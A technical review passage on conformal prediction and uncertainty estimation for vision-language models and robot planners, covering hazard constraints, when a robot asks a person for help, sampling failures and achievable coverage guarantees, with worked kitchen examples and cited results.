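Models also tend to give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two language models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, so upgrading every member of an ensemble may make it less diverse. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three independently trained VLMs confidently gave the same wrong answer and ignored the relevant visual evidence.

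For safety constraints, VLMs' errors may lean toward missing hazards. In *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025), VLMs explored simulated homes and reported hazards. The best model had an F1 score of about 35 percent, compared with 98 percent for a human inspector. F1 combines precision, the share of reports that are correct, with recall, the share of hazards found. Precision was far higher than recall across models, so they shared a tendency to overlook hazards. Newer models have probably improved, but a unanimous "no hazard" still deserves less trust than a unanimous "hazard".

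Rewording the prompt takes fewer resources than running several models. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that averaging a robot model's confidence over differently worded versions of the same instruction consistently reduced its calibration error. Averaging can cancel out errors that depend on the wording, but errors that come from the image or the training data are likely to remain in every version.

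### Repeated inference on altered images

In *Conformal Prediction Meets Test-Time Uncertainty in Vision Foundation Models*, Liu and Mohanty tested whether repeated inference helps two models that a robot could use for grounding. CLIPSeg labels each pixel with the best-matching text prompt, and Grounding DINO draws boxes around objects named in text. They used images from KITTI, a standard collection of street scenes filmed from a car.

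The researchers compared a single pass with three kinds of repetition. For dropout, they ran the model ten times with random parts of the network switched off. For augmentation, they ran it on eight rotated or flipped versions of the image. For a hybrid method, they combined five passes on the original image with five on a flipped copy. The table gives the results in percent for a 90 percent coverage target.

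| Inference | CLIPSeg, all pixels | CLIPSeg, pixels of dynamic objects | Grounding DINO, objects | Grounding DINO, objects in bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 89.8 | 57.9 | 67.2 | 65.3 |
| Dropout | 89.8 | 57.9 | 77.5 | 76.8 |
| Augmentation | 90.0 | 72.4 | 69.5 | 67.8 |
| Hybrid | 89.5 | 70.7 | 69.5 | 67.8 |

The first column doesn't measure coverage in the usual sense, because the nonconformity score for CLIPSeg was entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the labels and doesn't involve the correct label. Calibration therefore ensured only that the system accepted about 90 percent of pixels, whether or not it labelled them correctly. Liu and Mohanty report that the error rate among accepted pixels, averaged over all possible thresholds, was 0.89 for a single pass and 0.83 with augmentation. Taken literally, this means most accepted labels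 were wrong.

The single-pass system rejected pixels of dynamic objects far more often than background pixels, and augmentation reduced this problem. Dropout produced exactly the same CLIPSeg results as a single pass but required ten times as much computation.

For Grounding DINO, the score did use the correct label, and coverage fell well short of the target. With a single pass, it was 60, 67 and 70 percent for targets of 80, 90 and 95 percent, or about three quarters of the target each time. This pattern would arise if the detector drew no matching box for about a quarter of the objects and the threshold was set using only the rest. Raising the threshold would not recover the missing boxes. With dropout, the detector found more objects but kept many poor boxes. *Conformal Prediction for Reliable Test-Time Uncertainty in Robotic Vision*, a shorter version of the study, reports 69.8 percent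 for the hybrid instead of 69.5, which makes no practical difference.

### Hidden states and embeddings

Developers with access to a VLM's internals can use its hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing an image, instead of its words. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight fitted on labelled scenes, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability of a hazard. Marques and colleagues use such a probe in their driving monitor.

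A probe adds almost no running time because the model computes the hidden states anyway. However, it picks up whatever separates hazardous from harmless scenes in its training data. If most of the hazardous scenes come from one kitchen, the probe may detect the kitchen rather than the hazard. The developer also has to refit the probe whenever the model changes.

Hidden states can also reveal unusual situations without any examples of failure. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) measures how far a robot model's current hidden state lies from those in successful runs. On 600 simulated runs of the robot model π0, this distance reached an AUC of 0.92, while signals based on token probabilities reached at most 0.66. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance. Results were much weaker elsewhere, with an AUC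 of only 0.56 to 0.58 on one of four task collections. *SentryVLA* separately uses conformal prediction to bound how far a proposed motion deviates from a human demonstration.

The distance detects unfamiliar situations, so it can miss errors in safety constraints inferred for familiar ones, such as a laptop on a kitchen counter.

Embedding distance needs no text generation. Models such as CLIP convert an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers, and the more similar the lists, the better the sentence is supposed to describe the image. A robot could compare each camera image with "a glass of water above a laptop" and treat high similarity as a warning. CoSMO, a method that updates its bound after deployment, uses an embedding distance as its score. However, models such as CLIP respond more to which objects are present than to how they are arranged, so a glass safely beside the laptop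 may score almost as high as one above it.

### What a poor signal does to the prediction sets

By the rank argument, conformal prediction stays valid even with a poor confidence signal, but the prediction sets grow. If a model is often confidently wrong, many correct answers in the calibration set get high nonconformity scores. The threshold then rises until the sets include enough of the correct answers, and this lets in more wrong answers too.

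Suppose the kitchen robot uses the ten-sample vote. In 91 of the 99 calibration scenes, the correct answer gets at least one vote. In the other eight, all ten samples agree on the same wrong answer, so the correct answer has no votes and a score of 1, the highest possible. With α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, which is below 1, so the robot can still rule out answers without votes. With α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, which is exactly 1, so every answer passes in every scene, even when all ten samples agree on the correct one.

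More samples wouldn't help if the model repeats the same mistake each time, but a finer signal, such as token probabilities, might. Suppose the token probabilities in those eight scenes are at least 0.04 for the correct answer and usually below 0.01 for the implausible ones. A cut-off of 0.04 would then include the correct answers and rule out most of the others. A signal should therefore rank the unlikely answers sensibly, even when the model's first choice is wrong.

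Ding's figures show that confident errors alone can exceed the permitted error rate, α. GPT-4.1 was wrong with at least 80 percent agreement in 37 percent of all cases (0.77 × 0.48), which left the correct answer at most a fifth of the votes. At any α well below 0.37, a conformal predictor built on those votes would have to keep every answer with at least a fifth of the votes, and probably many with fewer. For a yes-or-no question about a hazard, the prediction set would often contain both "hazard" and "no hazard", and the robot would have to stop or ask even when carrying a dry sponge.

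## When should the robot ask a person, and when should it act cautiously by itself?

A robot can sometimes carry on without asking a person even when its prediction set contains several answers. If the answers are actions, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave, the robot can't do both to be sure of including the right one, so a person has to choose. Constraints are easier to handle because the robot can obey several at once.

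| Prediction set | If the answers are actions | If the answers are constraints |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Carry it out | Enforce it |
| Several answers | Ask a person to choose | Enforce all of them, and ask if no route remains |
| Only "none of the above" | Hand over to a person | Stop and hand over |
| No answers | Stop or turn back | Stop and hand over |

"None of the above" means that the right answer is missing from the list, whereas "no constraint" means that the glass may move freely. If "none of the above" appears alongside other answers, the robot should ask a person as well as enforce the other answers.

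Sets with one answer can also be wrong more often than the error bound α, because the bound is an average over all scenes. For example, if half of all scenes produce a one-answer set and all the errors allowed by α = 0.1 fall in that half, the robot is wrong in 20 percent of the scenes where it acts without asking. For a robot that looks for hazards, the riskiest one-answer set is "no constraint".

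### Enforcing every answer at once

Let R(y) be the region that answer y forbids. A robot that enforces its whole prediction set C(x) keeps the glass out of the combined region

U(x) = ⋃ R(y), taken over all answers y in C(x).

If the set contains the right answer y*, then U(x) contains R(y*), and so

P(R(y*) lies inside U(x)) ≥ P(y* is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

The bound on missed constraints therefore also applies to the robot's behaviour without a person's help, provided that the robot maps each answer to the right place. Speed limits work the same way, with the robot following the strictest one. The robot can violate constraints less often than the bound allows because answers overlap. For example, if the right answer for a laptop is "avoid the space above it" and the set contains only "avoid the space above and around it", the set misses the right answer, but the robot still avoids the space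 above the laptop.

At α = 0.1, the set for the laptop contained only these two answers, so enforcing both means enforcing the wider one. How much this hinders the arm depends on the layout of the counter. Suppose the arm can carry the glass through a strip 60 centimetres deep, between the wall and the limit of its reach. The laptop is 25 centimetres deep, and "around" adds a margin of 20 centimetres. If the laptop touches the wall, the forbidden region takes up 45 centimetres and leaves 15, which is enough for a glass 8 centimetres wide. A detour of 40 centimetres then takes one extra second at the usual speed.

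If someone has pulled the laptop 10 centimetres away from the wall, only 5 centimetres remain in front of it, and the glass no longer fits. The narrower constraint alone would leave 25 centimetres. Asking is now worth the interruption, and the robot can ask specifically, "May I carry the glass within 20 centimetres of the laptop?" It keeps enforcing both constraints until someone answers. Waiting is harmless when the arm is holding a glass of water, but not when it is holding a pan over a lit burner.

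At α = 0.01 the set contained all four answers. "No constraint" adds no forbidden region, and "slow down near it" adds only a speed limit, so the robot can still move anywhere outside the widest forbidden region. But if every set contains every answer, the robot gives a sponge or a chopping board on the counter as much space as it gives a laptop.

### Asking a person to choose

KnowNo, a language-model planner built by Ren and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind, was the first to use conformal prediction to decide when a robot needs help. Given an instruction and a text description of the scene, the language model generates four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here", and prompts the model to pick a letter. This second prompt is needed because the probability of a whole sentence, unlike that of a single letter, depends heavily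 on its length.

The software then forms the prediction set from the letter probabilities. If the set has one option, the robot carries out that option. Otherwise, a person picks the right option from the set, supplies a step if the right option is E, or halts the robot if the right option is missing. If the person always responds correctly and the robot carries out each step successfully, the task fails only when the set lacks the right option, so the coverage guarantee becomes a guarantee on task completion.

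In one hardware experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food with only partial information about a simulated person's preferences. With a target success rate of 75 percent, KnowNo planned correctly in 76 percent of 50 trials and completed the task in 74 percent. It asked for help at 58 percent of steps and at least once in 92 percent of trials. A rule based on the model's raw probabilities needed help at 72 percent of steps to reach the same planning success rate. Without help, the robot completed the task in 38 percent of trials.

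A second experiment, in an office kitchen, had a target success rate of 85 percent. Some instructions were potentially unsafe, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when one of the two bowls was metal. KnowNo planned correctly in 87 percent of trials and asked for help in 67 percent, but the robot completed only 76 percent of the tasks. The guarantee doesn't cover failures in carrying out a correct plan. In a test without the robot, the planner was GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E. Planning success stayed at 87 percent, but the help rate rose to 86 percent.

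These help rates don't predict how often a household robot would interrupt its owner, because the researchers deliberately wrote ambiguous tasks.

### Reducing the number of questions

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extended this approach to teams. Each robot can choose among 28 actions, so a single planner for 15 robots would have to score 28¹⁵ (about 5 × 10²¹) combinations. In the paper's planner, S-ATLAS, the robots choose in turn, and each forms its own prediction set after seeing the earlier choices, so a person can tell which robot needs help.

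With GPT-3.5 and a target of 90 percent, the plans were correct in 94.6 percent of missions, and robots asked for help with 4.4 percent of decisions. At a target of 95 percent, the figures were 96.6 and 8.1 percent. With the small open-weight model Llama 2 7B, robots asked for help with 25 percent of decisions at the lower target and 40 percent at the higher one. Even at a rate of 4.4 percent, three robots that each make ten decisions in a long mission would ask 1.3 questions on average.

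Before asking a person, an uncertain S-ATLAS robot can ask its teammates to choose again in a different order. In two of five test scenarios, this reduced the prediction sets to one action each. Wang and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds because the order can also vary in the calibration data. However, a robot that keeps changing the order until every set contains one action uses only the orders in which the model is confident, and the model will be wrong in some of those. The same problem would arise if a kitchen robot reworded its hazard question until the VLM gave a confident answer.

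A safer way to reduce questions is to improve the model's scores before calibration. In *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024), the language model reasons about an instruction's ambiguity and safety before it scores the options. This planner asked far fewer needless questions than KnowNo at the same target success rates. It also had the lowest "unsafe contamination rate", a measure of how often unsafe options end up in the prediction set. Unsafe options are a problem when a person chooses from the set, because a hurried user might pick the metal bowl, whereas an unnecessary constraint in a set of constraints only makes the robot more cautious.

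### Telling ambiguity from incapability

Asking a person doesn't help when the robot can't do what the person wants. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this with uncertainty-aware policy steering. A motion model trained on human demonstrations proposes ten movements. A second model predicts what the cameras would see after each one, and a VLM describes the predicted outcomes in words. Another VLM then scores how well each outcome matches the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option.

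If the calibrated set contains one movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question, rewrites the instruction using the answer, and scores the options again. If it contains only "none of the above", a person takes over the controls, and the robot later trains on the corrections.

In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the proposed movements either put a block in one of the two back holes, left or right, or fail. When the user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the two holes get probabilities of 0.42 and 0.39, so the robot asks which one the user wants. When the user asks for the front left hole, "none of the above" gets a probability of 0.87, so the robot requests a demonstration.

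A VLM rarely spreads its confidence this sensibly when asked directly. If all ten movements use the right-hand hole, it tends to approve that hole and forget that the user might be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the VLM list the possible intentions θ behind the instruction L, estimate how likely each one is, and score the options separately for each intention. The final score of option y is

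P(y | L) = Σ_θ P(y | θ) × P(θ | L).

Suppose the VLM assigns a probability of 0.6 to the user being right-handed and 0.4 to the user being left-handed. If the user is right-handed, it assigns 0.95 to the right-hand hole and 0.05 to "none of the above". If the user is left-handed, it swaps those two values. The right-hand hole then scores 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, and "none of the above" scores 0.41. With both in the prediction set, the robot asks. A kitchen robot could treat hidden facts the same way. If it can't see into a mug, it could score the constraints for a full mug and an empty one, then ask whether there is anything in it.

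The researchers calibrated on 80 instructions, half of them ambiguous, and compared nine combinations of three scores and three ways of forming prediction sets. With a target of 85 percent, conformal prediction with the intention-based score gave the best balance between coverage and the number of questions the robot asked. Step-by-step reasoning without separate intentions often led the robot to ask almost every time.

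The next test used a real arm that placed a cup in one of two bins. The table shows the results, in percent, for 20 ambiguous instructions, such as "just put the cup away".

| Method | Succeeded | Acted and failed | Stopped for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM choice without calibration | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Calibrated sets with questions | 65 | 10 | 25 |
| Calibrated sets with questions, after training on corrections | 80 | 20 | 0 |

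Calibration cut failed actions from eight to two. After training, successes rose, but so did failures, from two to four, because the robot no longer stopped for help. With 20 trials, this increase could be due to chance, but it shows why success rate alone is a poor measure of safety. The test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions, so the hardware results don't show how well the system handles new wording. The guarantee also assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are correct.

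Separating the two cases also reduced the work for people. In the cup task, a person intervened during 6 percent of the robot's steps, compared with 10 percent when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16 percent when disagreement among several motion models triggered the request. A spoken answer counted as one step, however long it took.

The laptop scene has the same two cases. If the set contains both a narrow and a wide constraint and only the wide one blocks the route, asking a person which one applies can let the robot proceed. If the set contains only the wide constraint, there is nothing to clarify, and the robot should ask someone to move the laptop.

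### Trying the answers one at a time

A robot can also act on a prediction set without asking a person if it can undo its mistakes. *CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a wheeled robot that searches an unfamiliar home for an object such as a bed. At each stop, the software finds several directions free of obstacles, and GPT-5 Nano scores how promising each one looks. The robot discards directions that score below a calibrated threshold and takes the best of the rest. If none are left, it turns back and tries an earlier alternative.

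In simulation, the threshold was only 0.06, for an allowed error rate of 30 percent. The best direction overall is always in the set unless the set is empty, so calibration mainly determines when the robot gives up on a branch. Even so, the success rate rose with calibration from 81 to 86 percent in one collection of simulated homes and from 68.5 to 77 percent in another. In real apartments, with an allowed error rate of 45 percent, the robot found the object in 20 of 24 trials with calibration and 16 of 24 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

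The guarantee is that, with the chosen probability, the threshold doesn't remove the route to the object. To reach the object, the robot also needs enough time to explore every remaining branch. Exploring them all is reasonable in a search, where a wrong turn adds only a few metres of travel. But a robot that tried out safety constraints in order of likelihood could learn the right one only after spilling water on the laptop.

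### What changes when the answer is a constraint

Nearly all of this work calibrates the choice of an action or a plan, and its methods need several changes before they apply to constraints. First, they must handle several constraints that hold at once. If someone asks for a soda and either of two cans will do, KnowNo's guarantee requires only that the prediction set contain one of them. A set of constraints must contain every one that applies, because a robot that keeps water away from the laptop but not from the phone beside it has still missed a hazard.

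The set must therefore contain every true constraint. Yuan and colleagues use a score with this property because they want the robot to ask about all plausible options. If Y* is the set of right answers, the score for a scene is

s(x, Y*) = 1 − min P(y | x), taken over all y in Y*.

The threshold then depends on the correct answer to which the model assigned the lowest probability. This works badly if the probabilities of all the answers must sum to 1, because the least likely of five true constraints can then have a probability of at most 0.2, and so a score of at least 0.8, even with a perfect model. If many calibration scenes contain several hazards, the threshold rises until the prediction sets include almost everything. A developer can avoid this by asking the model a separate yes-or-no question about each object and relation, so that each constraint has its own probability.

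The calibration labels also change. For KnowNo, labelling 400 single-step scenes with the right action took about an hour and a half. For constraints, someone has to list every constraint that should hold in each scene, and any hazard they overlook is also missing from the error count.

Finally, task completion no longer reveals errors. A user notices when a robot fetches the wrong object, but if the robot carries water over a keyboard without spilling any, the task succeeds and the result doesn't show that it missed a constraint. The completion rates in these experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often a robot would miss a hazard.

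### When the person is wrong

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. This is plausible when the robot asks about the person's own wishes, such as which bowl they meant, but less plausible when it asks about hazards. For example, a guest may not know whether a bowl is safe in the microwave.

If people sometimes answer incorrectly, the chance of failure is at most

α + P(the robot asks and the person answers incorrectly).

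In the kitchen experiment, α was 0.15 and the robot asked a person in 67 percent of trials. If people got 5 percent of their answers wrong, the guaranteed planning success would fall from 85 percent to about 82 percent, and if they got 20 percent wrong, to about 72 percent. Wang and colleagues point out that in a task with several steps, a wrong answer can also lead to situations unlike those in the calibration data, which contain only correct decisions.

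A stricter target can raise the failure bound if people tire of questions. Suppose that at α = 0.1 a robot asks in 30 percent of scenes and people get 5 percent of their answers wrong. The failure bound is then 11.5 percent. At α = 0.01 the robot asks in 90 percent of scenes, and people who have stopped reading the questions get 15 percent wrong, which raises the bound to 14.5 percent.

One remedy is to include the helper in the calibration. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, November 2026) does this for models that turn images and instructions directly into motion. A small added network estimates how far the model's next movement would differ from an expert's, and the robot asks for help when the estimate exceeds a threshold λ. To choose λ, the researchers run complete tasks with each candidate threshold and count the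 failures. Testing decisions separately wouldn't be enough, because each request for help changes what happens next.

A candidate passes if so few failures would be unlikely at the maximum allowed failure rate ε. With N runs and F failures, the test calculates

p = P(B ≤ F), where B is binomial with N trials and probability ε.

With K candidates and a total error probability of δ, a threshold passes if p ≤ δ/K. For 200 runs, ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and 20 candidates, this means at most 25 runs (12.5 percent) may fail. Among the thresholds that pass, the robot uses the one that led to the fewest requests for help. The bound covers the helper's mistakes because every failed run counts, whoever caused it, but this holds only if the same kind of helper is available later.

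The method met its success target in 11 of 12 combinations of model and simulated task collection, and missed it by 1.1 percentage points in the other. With the model π0-FAST, average success rose from 62.8 to 72.0 percent, compared with 65.5 percent when the robot asked equally often at random moments. But the robot asked at 49 percent of decision points, and at 66 percent on long tasks, where it still succeeded in only 42.7 percent of runs. The expert that answered these requests was another trained model, and few people would tolerate so many. Calibrating with real people would also be slow, because testing 20 thresholds on 200 one-minute runs each would take 67 hours.

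A robot that enforces every constraint in its prediction set depends much less on people, because it needs an answer only when the constraints leave no route. If the answer is late or never comes, the constraints stay in place. The remaining danger is that a person lifts a constraint that should hold. If the robot asks in 5 percent of scenes and people lift a true constraint in 20 percent of those, the bound on missed constraints rises by one percentage point.

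## What if the model never proposes the right constraint?

The developer wrote the four possible answers about the laptop, so the right one was always available. But a developer can't list every hazard in advance. If the robot asks its VLM an open question, such as "What must the glass not pass above?", the only candidates are the answers the model generates. Calibration sets a threshold for which of these candidates to keep, so if none of them mentions the laptop, no threshold can add it to the prediction set.

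Statisticians call this a sampling failure, meaning that none of the candidates a generative model produced is correct. Let p₀ be its probability. Let α_sel be the probability that the threshold removes every correct candidate in a scene where the model produced at least one. Then

P(miss) = p₀ + (1 − p₀) × α_sel.

Suppose the VLM answers the open question ten times per scene, and in 8 percent of scenes none of the ten answers is correct. Keeping every answer would still miss the hazard in those scenes, so no threshold can meet a target of 5 percent. A target of 10 percent can be met only if the threshold removes the correct candidates in at most 2.2 percent (0.02/0.92) of the remaining scenes.

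With a fixed list, a threshold that is too high makes the robot overcautious, because every answer passes, including the right one. When the question is open, only answers that the model wrote can pass, so the robot still misses the hazard in 8 percent of scenes. A reader can't tell from the prediction sets that the robot has failed to meet its 5 percent target.

### More samples or a better question

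Drawing more samples helps less than one might expect. *MiRD* (Hu, Wang et al., 2026) measured how often language models failed to produce a correct answer to trivia questions. The table shows the failure rates, in percent, for two sizes of Llama 3.1.

| Model | 5 samples | 10 samples | 15 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 17.8 | 13.8 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| 70 billion parameters | 6.9 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

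The smaller model's failure rate falls only from 17.8 percent with five samples to 10.7 percent with twenty, because the model almost never answers some questions correctly. If every question were equally hard and the samples were independent, the rate would fall to 0.1 percent. A larger model doesn't always help much either. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, drew 50 answers per question from two sizes of Qwen3. The model with 8 billion parameters answered 61.1 percent of the questions correctly at least once, and the model with 32 billion answered 66.0 percent.

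These are text questions, many of them about obscure facts, and the models are small by current standards, so the failure rates don't carry over to household hazards. The diminishing returns from drawing more samples probably carry over, since a VLM that mistakes a closed laptop for a tray will tend to repeat the mistake in every sample.

Asking narrower questions may help more. In Brunke and colleagues' test, GPT-4o missed far fewer constraints when each prompt covered only one object and one relation. But closed questions again limit the model to the fixed list, and the robot can ask only about objects it has detected. Predictive Semantic Safety, another method for robots, has the same limitation because its object inventory is fixed.

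### The smallest error rate a developer can promise

A developer can at least find out which targets are feasible. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, do this by counting the sampling failures in the calibration set. Their rule looks for a threshold at which

(number of calibration scenes missed + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

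The 1 in the numerator allows for a miss in the new scene. A threshold that keeps every candidate gives the fewest misses, because only the sampling failures remain. With 8 such failures in 99 scenes, the smallest feasible α is (8 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 9 percent. Li and colleagues give a slightly lower limit that leaves out the added 1. Their limit would be 8 percent here, but no threshold would satisfy their rule at that target.

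The method was tested with five language models on six collections of text questions, using 20 samples per question. Coverage typically fell short of its target when the target error rate was below the limit, and met or closely tracked its target when the rate was above the limit.

The limit is an estimate, since eight failures in 99 independent scenes are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 14 percent. The guarantee also assumes that the developer chose α before seeing the calibration results. A developer who picks the lowest feasible rate after seeing them will often claim a lower failure rate than the true one.

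*MiRD* bounds the two kinds of error separately instead of requiring one overall target. Its bound on sampling failure is the same 9 percent, averaged over possible calibration sets. If the developer allows a selection error of 5 percent, the bound on the total error is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.05, or just under 14 percent. This is a weaker guarantee than 5 percent, but it covers hazards the model never proposed.

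For the selection part of this bound, Hu and colleagues must also assume that scores from calibration and scores from new scenes are comparable. During calibration, *MiRD* scores the known correct answer even if the model never produced it, but in a new scene it can score only what the model wrote. Hu and colleagues also give a simpler argument for their score, which is based on how many samples agree. A correct answer that never appears gets the highest possible score, so including these cases can only raise the threshold and keep more candidates.

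Other methods calibrate only on cases in which a correct candidate appeared. Their guarantee covers only such cases, and the robot has no way to detect whether it is in one. Azizi reports that when Qwen3-8B was given a set of hard factual questions, a correct answer appeared among the samples for only 36.7 percent of them, and coverage was also 36.7 percent, against a nominal target of 90 percent. A classifier that predicted from the question alone whether a correct answer would appear helped somewhat. Across many models and datasets, coverage averaged 74 percent on the questions it selected and 65 percent overall. A robot maker who advertises "90 percent coverage" should therefore say whether the figure includes scenes in which the model never named the hazard.

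### An answer that stands for everything else

To reach a target below the failure rate, the prediction set needs an element that covers answers the model didn't propose. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) adds a symbol for "everything else" and guarantees that the set contains either the correct answer or this symbol with probability at least 1 − α. Including the symbol every time would satisfy the guarantee but give the robot no information, so the method has to estimate when the correct answer is likely to be missing.

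The missing mass is the total probability of all answers that the model could give but hasn't given yet. The Good–Turing estimate of it is the number of answers that appeared exactly once divided by the number of samples. Suppose that in ten samples the VLM names the laptop six times, a phone twice, and a cookbook and a power strip once each. Two answers appeared once, so the estimated missing mass is 2/10, or 20 percent. To help judge whether another query is worthwhile, Noorani and colleagues estimate how much it would reduce the missing mass. Their estimate is 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of answers that appeared exactly twice in t samples. Only the phone appeared twice here, so the estimated drop is 2/100, or two percentage points.

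The symbol's nonconformity score is 2 minus the estimated missing mass. Answers the model produced score at most 1, so the symbol enters a set only if the threshold is above 1. In the kitchen example, 91 of the 99 calibration scenes score at most 1, and the other eight, which are sampling failures, score higher. At α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, which is the fourth smallest score among the failures. If the four failures with the largest estimated missing mass have estimates of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the threshold is 1.7, and the robot adds the symbol to the set in every scene where the estimate is at least 0.3.

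This works badly when the model is consistently wrong. If all ten samples name the same wrong object, the estimated missing mass is zero. If that happened in five of the eight failures, the fourth-largest estimate would be zero, the threshold would rise to 2, and the symbol would appear in every set. The guarantee would still hold, but the symbol would no longer distinguish one scene from another.

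The published results differ widely. On grade-school maths problems with a 95 percent target, Noorani and colleagues' method included the symbol in 16 percent of sets on average, compared with 61 and 70 percent for two earlier methods that they extended with the same symbol. Azizi later tested their calibration rule on 29 combinations of models and question sets with a 90 percent target. The rule added the symbol to 85 percent of sets, but the correct answer was missing in only 38 percent of those cases. The Good–Turing estimate detected missing answers with an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance. Azizi's own trained detector reached 0.78 and flagged 46 percent of questions. The estimate measures how varied the model's answers are, which is a poor guide to whether the correct answer is among them.

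Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, uses a simpler rule with the same kind of guarantee. The method ranks the distinct answers by frequency, places a "none of these" flag after the last one, and calibrates how far down the ranking the prediction set must reach. If no correct answer appears, the flag's position counts as the correct answer's rank.

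Suppose calibration gives a threshold of two, so the set contains the top two items in the ranking. If seven of ten samples name the laptop and three name the phone, the flag ranks third and is left out. If all ten name the laptop, the flag ranks second and is included. The robot therefore gets a warning when the samples agree but not when they are split between the two objects.

Across five benchmarks, GPT-4.1 gave no correct answer in 20 samples for 0.5 to 26.8 percent of questions. With a 90 percent target, silent misses, in which the set contained neither a correct answer nor the flag, occurred for 2.0 to 4.4 percent of questions, well below the permitted 10 percent. But on the three benchmarks where the threshold was two, the flag appeared for 72 to 90 percent of questions.

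*Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calibrates the number of samples. A small model predicts from the question how many attempts the language model will need to produce an acceptable answer, and calibration adds a margin. If the total exceeds the sampling budget, the system abstains. In the paper's tests, GPT-4o-mini solved about 85 percent of competition maths problems within 25 attempts, so any error target below 15 percent required the system to abstain on some problems. Before moving, a robot could use such a predictor to decide whether more queries are worth the wait.

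### Abstaining is not the same as finding hazards

Some methods with similar names bound the opposite error. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets a model reply "I don't know" and bounds how often its remaining answers are correct. Those answers were correct 75.0 percent of the time on average across six datasets. For a robot, this would limit spurious constraints, but a VLM that correctly names one hazard out of four and omits the other three would get a perfect score.

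*Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) has the same aim but works with images. A calibrated filter had to abstain on more than 80 percent of claims about which objects were present to keep false ones below 5 percent. The method therefore also lets the system zoom in on the image or crop it and check the claim again, which recovers some of the lost answers. A robot could also use a second look to find new candidates, which would reduce p₀, but the experiments tested only existing claims.

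Calibration has to include the second look. If the robot takes a second look only after deployment, its new scores are no longer exchangeable with the calibration scores, and the guarantee fails. The guarantee also fails if the developer calibrated with a fixed number of samples but the robot decides case by case when to stop sampling.

### When two wordings are the same constraint

All these methods need a rule for deciding whether an answer is correct. For an open question about hazards, the label might be "do not carry the glass above the laptop", and the VLM might write "keep liquids away from the computer". The rule determines whether this counts as a sampling failure, and the choice of rule can matter more than the number of samples. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, an answer counted as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference exceeded a cut-off. Raising the cut-off from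 0.5 to 0.7 increased the failure rate with ten samples from 0.7 to 10.1 percent, for the same model and questions.

A matching rule that is too strict counts correct proposals as missing, and one that is too lenient hides real misses. If the rule accepts "be careful near the laptop" as a match for "do not pass above the laptop", the measured miss rate falls but the robot still carries water over the keyboard. Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove this risk. Mouzouni found that GPT-4.1, called once without a reference answer, approved 38 to 94 percent of wrong answers, depending on the task and the model that wrote them. If such a judge supplies the calibration labels, the guarantee applies only to correctness as the judge labels it.

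Robots have an advantage over chatbots here, because a constraint ends up as a region in space. A developer can compare regions instead of sentences and count a candidate y as covering the required constraint y* if

R(y*) lies inside R(y).

By this test, the wider of the two laptop constraints covers the narrower one, but not the other way round. For speed limits, a lower limit covers a higher one. The comparison should use the laptop's correct position for both regions, so that it tests the choice of constraint and not the accuracy of the depth camera. When the software merges similar candidates to count votes, it should keep the most restrictive version, because merging could otherwise remove the right constraint.

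### Scenes that need several constraints

Like KnowNo, these question-answering methods need only one acceptable answer in the set, whereas a robot has to respect every constraint that applies. Requiring every constraint in every scene is the safest alternative, but then one omission out of ten counts as much as ten out of ten. A middle course is to define the loss for a scene as the share of its required constraints that are missing:

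loss = (required constraints not covered)/(all required constraints).

If a counter holds a laptop, a phone and a power strip, and the robot covers only the first two, the loss is 1/3. The rule of Li and colleagues works unchanged for this loss because it comes from conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that bounds an average loss. The rule requires only that the loss stay between 0 and 1 and never rise as the prediction set grows. The developer replaces the number of missed scenes in the formula with the sum of the losses.

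Suppose each of 99 calibration scenes has at least one hazard. With every candidate kept, the VLM proposes all the required constraints in 83 scenes, half of them in 12, and none in 4. The smallest error rate the developer can promise depends on how an error is defined.

| What counts as an error | Total loss in 99 scenes | Smallest feasible rate |
|---|---|---|
| No required constraint named | 4 | 5% |
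| Share of required constraints missing | 12 × 0.5 + 4 = 10 | 11% |
| Any required constraint missing | 16 | 17% |

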